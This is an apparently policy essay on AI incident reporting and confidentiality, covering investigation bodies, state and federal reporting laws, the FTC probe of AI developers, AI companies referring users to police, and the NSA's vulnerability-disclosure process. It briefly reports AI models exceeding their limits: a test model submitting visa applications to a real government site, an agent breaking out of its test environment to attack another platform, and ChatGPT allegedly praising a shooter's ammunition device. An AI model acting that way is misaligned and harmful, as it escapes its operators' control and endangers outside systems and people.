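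England has applied the idea to health care. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which took its present form in October 2023, investigates failures in hospitals and other health services without assessing blame or liability. It can require people to answer questions. Most of what it gathers becomes "protected material", and staff who disclose it unlawfully commit an offence. They may release what is needed to address a serious and continuing safety risk. Otherwise, police, coroners and litigants who want the material generally have to apply to the High Court, which weighs the interests of justice against the effect on future investigations and patient safety.

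Bereaved families can reasonably object that when a hospital may have caused a death, they cannot see what may be the fullest account of it. The body answers that without protection the account would contain much less, and that families keep every other route to the facts, including medical records and the courts. The arrangement may also be less secure than it looks. In 2025 a review for the government recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and prosecutes health providers, and ministers agreed. A nurse may find a promise of confidentiality harder to believe when the investigator and the prosecutor work for the same organisation, even if the law keeps their files apart.

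### When investigators suspect a crime

Investigators who do not punish still need a rule for handling cases of sabotage and murder. In the United States, the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that someone may have caused the crash by an intentional criminal act. The FBI led the investigation of the hijackings of 11 September 2001 under this rule, with technical help from the NTSB. The NTSB keeps the lead when the cause is an ordinary mistake, even a fatal one.

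In France, a judge commonly investigates alongside the safety inquiry, and the two investigations can conflict. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, British safety investigators complained that the French judicial authorities had restricted their access to wreckage.

An English court found a useful dividing line in 2016. A vintage jet had crashed during the Shoreham air show the year before, killing 11 people, and the police wanted material from the accident investigators. The High Court gave them film from cameras inside the cockpit. It refused to hand over what the pilot had told the investigators, because other pilots might then refuse to speak. The film would have shown the same thing whether or not anyone trusted the investigators, whereas the interview depended on trust. (A jury later acquitted the pilot.)

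AI incidents produce both kinds of evidence. A computer's logs show which websites a model visited and what it typed there. An engineer's frank explanation of why nobody noticed for two months is more like the pilot's interview. A law could let prosecutors obtain the logs through the usual legal process and still protect the explanation.

### What the Atomic Energy Commission split left together

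The best-known American reform of a safety agency separated safety from promotion, but not from punishment. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics accused it of going easy on an industry it was supposed to help grow, and in October 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. One successor took over research, promotion and nuclear weapons, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. The NRC sets standards, inspects plants, receives their incident reports and can fine them.

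This combination is defensible. An unexpected reactor shutdown is hard to hide from on-site inspectors, so the regulator depends less on voluntary reports than NASA does. The regulator can also encourage candour without giving up its powers. For example, it often declines to penalise minor violations that a plant finds and corrects itself.

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, which led the operators to misjudge how much cooling water they had. Both the regulator and the reactor's manufacturer knew about the event, but neither gave operators elsewhere a clear warning. In March 1979 the crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. The regulator then set up an office to analyse operating experience, and the industry founded an institute that inspects plants and keeps its findings confidential.

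The nuclear model suits AI incidents that outsiders can see, such as an attack on another company's website, but it works poorly for near misses. If a safeguard stops a model from getting out of its test environment, perhaps ten people know, and all of them work for the developer.

### Who receives an AI incident report?

By late 2026, several governments had made reporting AI incidents mandatory or were trying to. Their systems resemble the nuclear regulator's more than NASA's aviation reporting system.

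| System | Who receives reports | Who can punish | Can police or intelligence agencies obtain them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS, for comparison | NASA | The FAA, but not by using the report | Only reports of crimes and accidents |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | Yes, if the state passes them on |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | That office and the Attorney General | Probably, as the law follows California's closely |
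| EU AI Act, most capable models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | European Commission, through the AI Office | Possibly, under national criminal law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US bill) | Commerce Department | Not yet clear | Yes |
| White House order of October 2026 | A system designed by a Pentagon official | No stated penalties | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Homeland Security and other federal agencies | Regulators generally cannot use the data for enforcement | Yes, for listed purposes |

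**California** was the first state to require these reports. Since January 2026, SB 53 has given developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent danger to life, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, according to the California Legislature. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The statute exempts the reports from public-records requests, but lets state officials send them to the federal government and other state agencies. Officials must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list doesn't include risks to the person who wrote the report. The public will get a less detailed yearly account, first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

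New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Developers will have 72 hours to report a qualifying event. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the new office will both administer the law and enforce parts of it against large developers, so a company will be reporting directly to an enforcer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists only four items for a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report this brief gives a prosecutor little evidence, but engineers at other companies won't learn much from it either.

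Both state laws also set a high threshold for what counts as an incident. In California, an incident generally has to involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. This definition would probably not have covered a 2026 case in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website after a practice form failed to load.

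The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Incidents involving high-risk systems must be reported separately to national market regulators. The AI Office can use what it learns to enforce the Act. It must keep the information confidential, but this does not override a company's duties under a member state's criminal law.

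Congress has not yet passed a reporting law for AI developers. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill from Congressman Nathaniel Moran that would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, stolen models and attempts to resist shutdown. The department could share the reports with the intelligence agencies and law enforcement. Commerce is an uneasy choice of recipient because it houses both CAISI, which would know how to interpret the reports, and the export-control bureau.

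thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill and that its head of federal affairs favours a common national standard for incident reporting. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that after the November elections, mandatory reporting to Congress could win enough votes from both parties to survive a veto. If so, the new Congress could also decide what officials may do with the reports, which matters as much as whether companies must file them.

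### A reporting system run from the security side

The White House acted before Congress. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must report incidents at once. Their statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), called this "not optional" and told companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, but named no penalty. The task force also has no statutory authority, as *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out, so a company that ignored the order might not be breaking any law. Few companies are likely to test this after the export-control order against Anthropic in June.

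Six days later, the task force assigned the design of the reporting system to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In May, civilian agencies had seemed likely to lead. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quoted the administration's AI Action Plan, which put NIST and CAISI in charge of bringing AI into incident-response standards. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force also plans a committee, including the Justice Department and the FTC, to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be the "cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). Clayton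 also wants candid talks with the companies, but people are usually less candid with law enforcement.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains voluntary guidance for developers that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in mid-October. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. It also defines near misses and asks developers to preserve evidence and find root causes. This covers far more than the state laws do, and the visa applications would probably qualify. But the guidance asks companies to share near misses with all three agencies, including the NSA, which collects intelligence. Under a system closer to aviation's, companies would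 report them only to NIST, which would remove names before warning the other two.

The argument for involving the security agencies from the start is serious. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, alongside nuclear power, aviation and some biological research, and calls for a compulsory reporting system to counter threats to national security. If a foreign state steals a model, or a model breaks into a power company, defenders may have only hours to respond. The staff of NASA's system deal with urgent hazards by removing the names and passing the reports on promptly. Reports of stolen models and attacks in progress could go straight to the security agencies under a published rule, while routine near misses stayed with the civilians.

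### What the cyber-threat law protects

For a decade, companies have shared technical signs of attacks, such as malicious addresses or ways around security controls, with the government under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Regulators may use the data to inform new rules on computer security, but not for enforcement against a company's lawful activities.

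The protection against police and intelligence agencies is much weaker. Homeland Security quickly passes the data to other departments, including Defense and Justice, and to the Director of National Intelligence. Officials may use it to respond to a specific threat of death or serious harm, and to prosecute listed crimes such as computer fraud, identity theft and espionage. The law therefore keeps the data from the regulator, who mainly threatens the company, but gives it to agencies that could threaten people whose details remain in the files. This may be sensible for a list of malicious addresses, but it would be a poor arrangement for AI incident reports, which could include pages of somebody's conversation.

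The law was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also shields companies' defensive monitoring from wiretap rules. In *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, Constantin (2026) expects that without the law, lawyers would be able to veto what companies share.

In July, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. A legal analysis published by Mondaq noted that the government had issued no guidance on confidentiality, and advised companies to consider whether regulators might use what they submitted. Part of the system has a promising design, however. The clearinghouse sends some flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, whose operators have coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988 and sometimes accept anonymous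 reports. The Pentagon sponsors the centre that runs the platform, but the centre must stay free of conflicts of interest and, much like NASA in aviation, cannot punish anyone.

### The Trade Commission asks for the files

The FTC's investigation of AI companies is the first real test of these arrangements. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. On 14 October, five days after the White House ordered companies to disclose their incidents, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and it told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is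 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the task force that issued the reporting order.

Much of this is ordinary accountability. The FTC is using its existing powers, and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that it has already used them against companies that failed to protect consumers' data. The subpoenas are civil, and the investigation began before the October disclosures, so the FTC did not trick companies into disclosing. Voluntary disclosure had also not been working very well. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNA reported that OpenAI and other companies later disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent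 researchers had found them.

Aviation's rules support the FTC on this point. The protections in NASA's reporting system exclude accidents, and a model breaking into another company's computers is much more serious than a near miss. The system also protects individuals who could lose their livelihoods, whereas a company worth a trillion dollars can afford lawyers and a fine. The FAA has a separate programme that lets airlines avoid civil penalties for violations they promptly disclose and fix. But an airline must disclose a violation before the FAA learns of it, and several AI companies waited too long to meet that condition.

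The opposing argument is that companies will be less candid in future reports. Hoefer observes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself. The government called them "fraudulent" the same day, and within three weeks Anthropic's executives faced demands for testimony. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. An engineer at another company, seeing this, could reasonably ask a lawyer before writing "we should have caught this in May", and the lawyer would advise against it. The FTC may also share subpoenaed files with other law enforcement agencies that agree to keep them confidential.

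Nobody can yet show that the subpoenas have discouraged disclosure. Companies were publishing more incidents in the weeks before the subpoenas, and any change afterwards could have several causes, including the White House order and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares. But the Danish and hospital evidence suggests that companies would stop reporting near misses first, because nobody outside the company would notice the omission.

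The task force seems to understand the problem when the reporter is a victim. On 12 November it discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It has announced no equivalent for AI developers. Victims deserve more sympathy than the company whose model attacked them, but the developer usually knows more about why the model attacked.

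A law could allow the FTC's investigation and still protect safety reports. The FTC could still demand logs, contracts and advertisements, and punish companies for harming outsiders and for hiding that harm. But it could not use a report that a company sent promptly to a civilian safety body, or the analysis written for that report, unless the company had lied in the report or deliberately broken the law. The FAA has worked under a similar restriction for half a century and still suspends pilots' licences.

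Such a law should also cover outside evaluators. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation extends to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR depends on companies for access to models and internal evidence. If anything companies show METR can end up in an FTC case, their lawyers have a reason to limit what it sees, and the public would lose one of its few independent sources on what these models do.

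## When AI companies report their users to the police

AI companies have reasons not to disclose their own near misses, but they now report their users to the police far more often than they used to. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It had previously made about 15 to 30 a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. If both figures are right, the rate has risen more than 25-fold without any American law requiring it.

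### From a flag to a police visit

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy statement from April, describes how a conversation can reach the police:

1. Software scans what users write and do for signs of violence or other banned activity.
2. A trained employee reads each flagged conversation in context, including any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The employee can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
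3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against a set of risk criteria, and mental health experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), an August post mostly about users in distress, disclosed an earlier version of this process. It said the company "may" refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police, but did not refer users who threatened only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. Noor Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were furious to learn that anyone was scanning their conversations. The 2026 policy is firmer about notifying the police and more flexible about the evidence, since a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time.

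Anthropic also combines automated monitoring with human review. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". This standard is broader than OpenAI's because it includes property. As written, it could cover a threat to burn down an empty warehouse.

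The public can't tell how well either system works. OpenAI has not said which countries its 200 referrals went to, how many led to charges, or how many concerned harmless people. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing this information. Anthropic's report on government requests does not count the referrals it makes on its own initiative, as noted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

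Evidence about mistaken bans is limited, but Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans. A company can easily restore an account, but nobody can undo a police search of someone's home. Because real plotters are so rare, some searches of harmless people are unavoidable.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees who read her descriptions of gun violence reportedly saw them as a sign of real danger and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, but the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT.

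On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself.

OpenAI staff had been arguing about such cases. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, they reviewed about ten of them to decide when the company should call the police. The investigators wanted many more referrals, according to the *Journal*'s sources, while the lawyers wanted more privacy for users. The company has said that too many referrals could also cause harm, for instance when officers arrive unannounced at a young person's home.

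One of the cases involved a Texas teenager who had role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded photographs of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him either, and as far as its employees know, he has not hurt anyone. On the reported facts, his messages look at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's. The reviewers had to choose without knowing the outcomes, which make OpenAI look right about Texas and wrong about Tumbler Ridge. I expect most police officers would have wanted to hear about both.

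After the killings, OpenAI revised its criteria, and its vice president Ann O'Leary said the company would have reported the account under the new rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in a statement that Altman also agreed to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and to review previously flagged cases under the new standard, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm the review when BetaKit asked about it. A referral in June 2025 would have given the police eight months' warning, but nobody knows what they would have done.

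Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits accusing OpenAI of wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. British Columbia filed its own suit in California in September 2026. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Sharma's party has since lost an election, and she has asked the new government to continue the case.

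The magazine *Mother Jones* has published what it says are parts of the conversations. In one, ChatGPT allegedly praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*, 2026). On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the logs secret. She allowed only narrow redactions of material such as practical advice on weapons (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

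The allegations describe two different failures. OpenAI did not report a user who may have been dangerous, and its model may have encouraged her. Engineers could fix the model's behaviour without knowing any user's name.

Solomon asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to examine OpenAI's model and advise him. On 10 April he said the institute had obtained all of the company's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). By 30 April he said the institute was still working out what it would receive, so it seems to have had to negotiate for the evidence. He complained that the government did not understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold", as quoted in Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. The institute does not appear to have published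 any findings. It is a sensible choice because its researchers could measure how often reviewers miss real threats or flag harmless people, and could do so without becoming part of a police investigation.

### What Bill C-34 requires and omits

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, on 10 June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk that their products produce harmful content and to have protocols for crises involving suicide, self-harm or violence. A new Digital Safety Commission could audit and inspect the companies and order them to comply, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

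Section 58(1) bears most directly on Tumbler Ridge. It would require each regulated company to give the commission a safety plan that discloses the company's criteria and procedures, "if any", for telling the RCMP about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so, and the section does not itself create a duty to report such users.

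The bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, although regulations could require services to block uploads of child abuse images, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. Future regulations will also set how many users a chatbot must have before the duties apply. Osler adds that the bill covers only systems that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and it is unclear which tutoring, fitness-coaching and customer-service bots that includes.

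Bill C-34 was still before Parliament at the end of September. Sharma also wanted changes to the Criminal Code, which the bill does not amend. Robert Diab, a law professor, thought existing offences and the bill's new duties would be enough, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, set out the main objection to a reporting duty in March, before the government introduced the bill. At the time, some people wanted to extend an earlier online-harms bill, C-63, to chatbots. Geist pointed out that C-63 exempted private messages and, apart from a narrow exception for child abuse material, did not require companies to search for harmful content. The government had added these safeguards after critics attacked a 2021 plan for monitoring and rapid reports to the police. A conversation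 with a chatbot has no audience, so Geist thought it deserved the same protection as an email or a search query. A company can't find dangerous users in such conversations without analysing what everyone writes.

He is right about the monitoring a reporting duty would involve, but OpenAI and Anthropic already do it. A duty would make their existing practice permanent, while smaller companies might have to start from nothing. The comparison with email is also incomplete, because a chatbot, unlike an email provider, answers its users' messages and may have helped with the plan. That gives its maker a good reason to check the model's answers.

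Geist preferred a law that made companies disclose their safety policies, and section 58(1) comes fairly close to that. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that even this section will encourage companies to report sensitive conversations, and that the police will receive messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. This seems plausible, because a company that has just filed its criteria with a regulator will not want to explain why it reported nobody.

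### The arrest in Florida

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge dated 30 September. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary". The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

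A threat followed by news of a gun is a strong reason to call the police. The criminal charge is harder to assess. The Florida statute covers written threats of a mass shooting sent in a way that lets another person view them. A paper diary entry would not normally qualify. Tom's Hardware suggested that a chatbot conversation might, presumably because the company's staff can read it. If a court agreed, Anthropic's monitoring would have supplied the evidence and helped turn a private message into an offence.

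Other referrals in 2026 had very different results. In Israel, prosecutors indicted a man who had allegedly told Claude that he would shoot his wife during their divorce. Police seized his legally owned handgun, and his wife told investigators that he had also threatened her, according to Gulf News' *He told AI he wanted to kill his wife. Police came knocking*. He has only been accused, but her account makes this one of the better public examples of a useful referral.

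In South Korea, police visited a man who had threatened to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. They found no explosives and decided he posed no danger. He said he had been swearing at Claude as a joke because its answers annoyed him, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). Anthropic had also reported a user in San Francisco who threatened its chief executive and said he had bought a rifle, but nobody arrested or charged him. A company is entitled to call the police about threats against itself, as any victim is, but its reviewers are then judging a danger to their own colleagues and may understandably be less patient with an angry customer.

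In a Brazilian case that OpenAI cites as a success, a farmer spent 54 days in custody after allegedly discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not see whether he raised the idea of violence or was responding to something the model wrote.

### Why American law does not make companies search

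The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids email and similar services from disclosing the contents of their users' messages. A company may disclose them to the police, but doesn't have to, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI (2025) uses nearly the same test in its policy for handling police requests.

The act may not cover chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT, but did not rule that it does not apply. If other courts make that ruling, AI companies will not need the emergency exception, and their own privacy policies might become the main limit on what they volunteer to the police.

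Child sexual abuse material is the main exception to this voluntary approach. An online service that learns of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that Congress funds, and can be fined heavily if it knowingly fails to. The statute that imposes this duty does not require companies to look for the material. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2025.

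Congress had a constitutional reason to stop there. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company searches its users' files for its own reasons and gives what it finds to the police, prosecutors can normally use it as evidence. If the government requires the search, a court may treat the company as an agent of the state. The search would then generally need a warrant, and no judge could issue one for hundreds of millions of people whom nobody suspects. A defence lawyer could ask the court to exclude the evidence, and a guilty person might go free.

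*United States v. Ackerman*, a 2016 federal appeals court decision, shows how easily this problem can arise. AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman as known child abuse material. AOL closed his account and forwarded the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, held that NCMEC was a government body, or at least acted as the government's agent. Its analyst had therefore carried out a government search by opening an email that nobody at AOL had read. Ackerman's conviction survived a later appeal because the investigators had acted in good faith, but other investigators could not rely on good faith so easily once the law was clear.

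The ruling gives AI companies a practical reason to have employees read conversations before sending them to the police. The police can usually read the messages an employee has already read without carrying out a new search, but if software forwards a year of unread conversations, they may need a warrant to open them.

Government pressure can make a company's search count as a government search even when no law requires it. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated some railway companies' drug tests this way. Federal rules permitted the tests without requiring them, but the government had removed the legal obstacles and made clear that it wanted the results. The Court still upheld the tests as a safety measure. Florida's prosecutors have demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten others, as part of a criminal investigation announced in the Florida Attorney General's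 *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. A defendant could argue that OpenAI searches conversations to avoid trouble with prosecutors. Courts have usually rejected such arguments when a company had its own business reasons for searching, as OpenAI plainly does. A law requiring the searches would make the argument much stronger.

### The therapist's duty to warn

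Therapists have faced a similar choice for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

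In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. Many states adopted a similar duty, while others allowed therapists to break confidentiality but did not require it.

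The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in states that adopted these rules at different times, and in 2014 he estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5 per cent. He suggested that patients with violent thoughts might hide them or avoid treatment, and that therapists might avoid such patients or not ask too many questions.

The estimate is large enough to call for caution. In a country with 20,000 homicides a year, 5 per cent would be 1,000 extra deaths. People in therapy commit only a small share of homicides, so the duty would have had to change the behaviour of a great many dangerous patients. States also adopted their rules during decades when drug markets, policing and psychiatric care were changing, and a comparison between states can't fully separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the duty. Edwards's study is a good reason not to assume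 that mandatory warnings save lives, but it is weak evidence for any particular number of deaths.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to chatbots. Driving a violent patient away from a competent therapist is a loss, but driving the same person away from a chatbot could be a loss or a gain, depending on whether the chatbot would have calmed them down or helped them plan violence. A therapist can also ask questions and watch a patient over several months, while a company's reviewer usually has only the text.

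### Four ways to handle a threat

A company could promise never to refer users to the police. It could still ban them, end their conversations and fix its model. OpenAI is already adding some such measures, such as automatically ending chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. The promise would preserve confidentiality better than any other policy. But very few people would defend a policy that barred an employee from alerting the police after reading a credible plan to kill someone within days.

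**Company discretion**, the present American system, lets reviewers consider the details of each case and is less likely to jeopardise prosecutions. Its main weakness is that companies can change the reporting threshold without any public decision, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge. They now have an incentive to report too much, because families can sue a company that stayed silent before a massacre, while someone subjected to a frightening and pointless police visit will find it much harder to win damages.

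A **mandatory duty** to report would give every company the same rule and let legislators debate it openly. A duty limited to threats the company already knew about would give companies a reason not to look for them. Requiring companies to look could endanger any resulting prosecutions. The child abuse law is a poor model because the images are themselves illegal, whereas a violent sentence may be a plan, a story or a bad joke. A narrower law could require a report once a human reviewer had found a specific and imminent threat to life. Such a law might have made no difference at Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's leaders had evidently not concluded that there was such a threat.

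**Referral to a health or crisis service first** would suit many of the doubtful cases. A trained counsellor could contact the user, ask about weapons and offer help, and would probably frighten a lonely teenager less than two armed officers would. The counsellor would still need the user's name, and many places have no such service or can't staff it at night. Counsellors would also need firm limits on what they told the police, or users would fear them as patients in Charleston feared the hospital.

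Companies already contact parents in some cases, and OpenAI has worked on alerts to a friend the user chooses. Both are poor substitutes for a crisis service. The charity Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Relatives can also be the intended victims, as Van Rootselaar's mother and brother were.

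The best arrangement probably combines several of these. Companies would report specific, imminent threats to someone's life directly to the police and refer unclear cases to a crisis service. The law would require them to publish their criteria and the results of their referrals, including false alarms, but would not require them to scan conversations. A civilian safety institute could check a sample of decisions with the names removed. The sample should include decisions not to report, since a count of referrals would not have revealed the decision about Van Rootselaar.

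## Agencies that both protect and spy: who should test frontier models

An institute that checks how a company handles threats has no use of its own for users' secrets. But if the NSA, the American agency with the most hacking expertise, tests the models themselves, it could also use one that hacks well. It is a dual-mission agency, which defends the government's systems and breaks into foreign ones. An executive order of June 2026 gave its director the power to decide which AI models are capable enough at hacking for early government review.

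### Repair or exploit

Suppose an NSA analyst is testing a model, and the model finds an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. If the NSA tells the software company, the company can repair the flaw for every customer. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, it can use it to read a foreign government's files, but American hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. Officials call these competing interests "equities". A purely defensive agency would have no reason to keep the flaw secret.

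The US government is meant to settle such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, it works like this:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one working day. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five working days to say so.
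3. Experts from those agencies have seven working days to agree on whether to disclose the flaw or keep it.
4. If they can't agree, a board from ten departments and agencies votes. Its members include Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the maker within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

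The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and what intelligence the government would lose by disclosing the flaw.

The charter allows agreements with companies or foreign partners to restrict what the government discloses. This gap matters for AI because developers that lend the government unreleased models will presumably want such agreements. The charter also predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is unclear whether a trick for bypassing a model's safeguards would count as a vulnerability.

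In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the software flaws that went through its own review, but that percentage doesn't measure how dangerous the undisclosed flaws were. The NSA reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft in early 2017 only after it had lost control of its attack code. Microsoft released a patch in March, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April. In May the WannaCry attack used the code to lock more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many victims had not installed the patch. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw earlier, they would have had years to do so instead of two months.

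### Who should protect civilian computers?

Congress first faced this conflict in the 1980s. President Reagan's 1984 directive NSDD-145 gave the NSA control over all government computers holding "sensitive but unclassified" information. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a short history from an advocacy group critical of the NSA, adds that John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a second directive extending the agency's authority to computers outside government.

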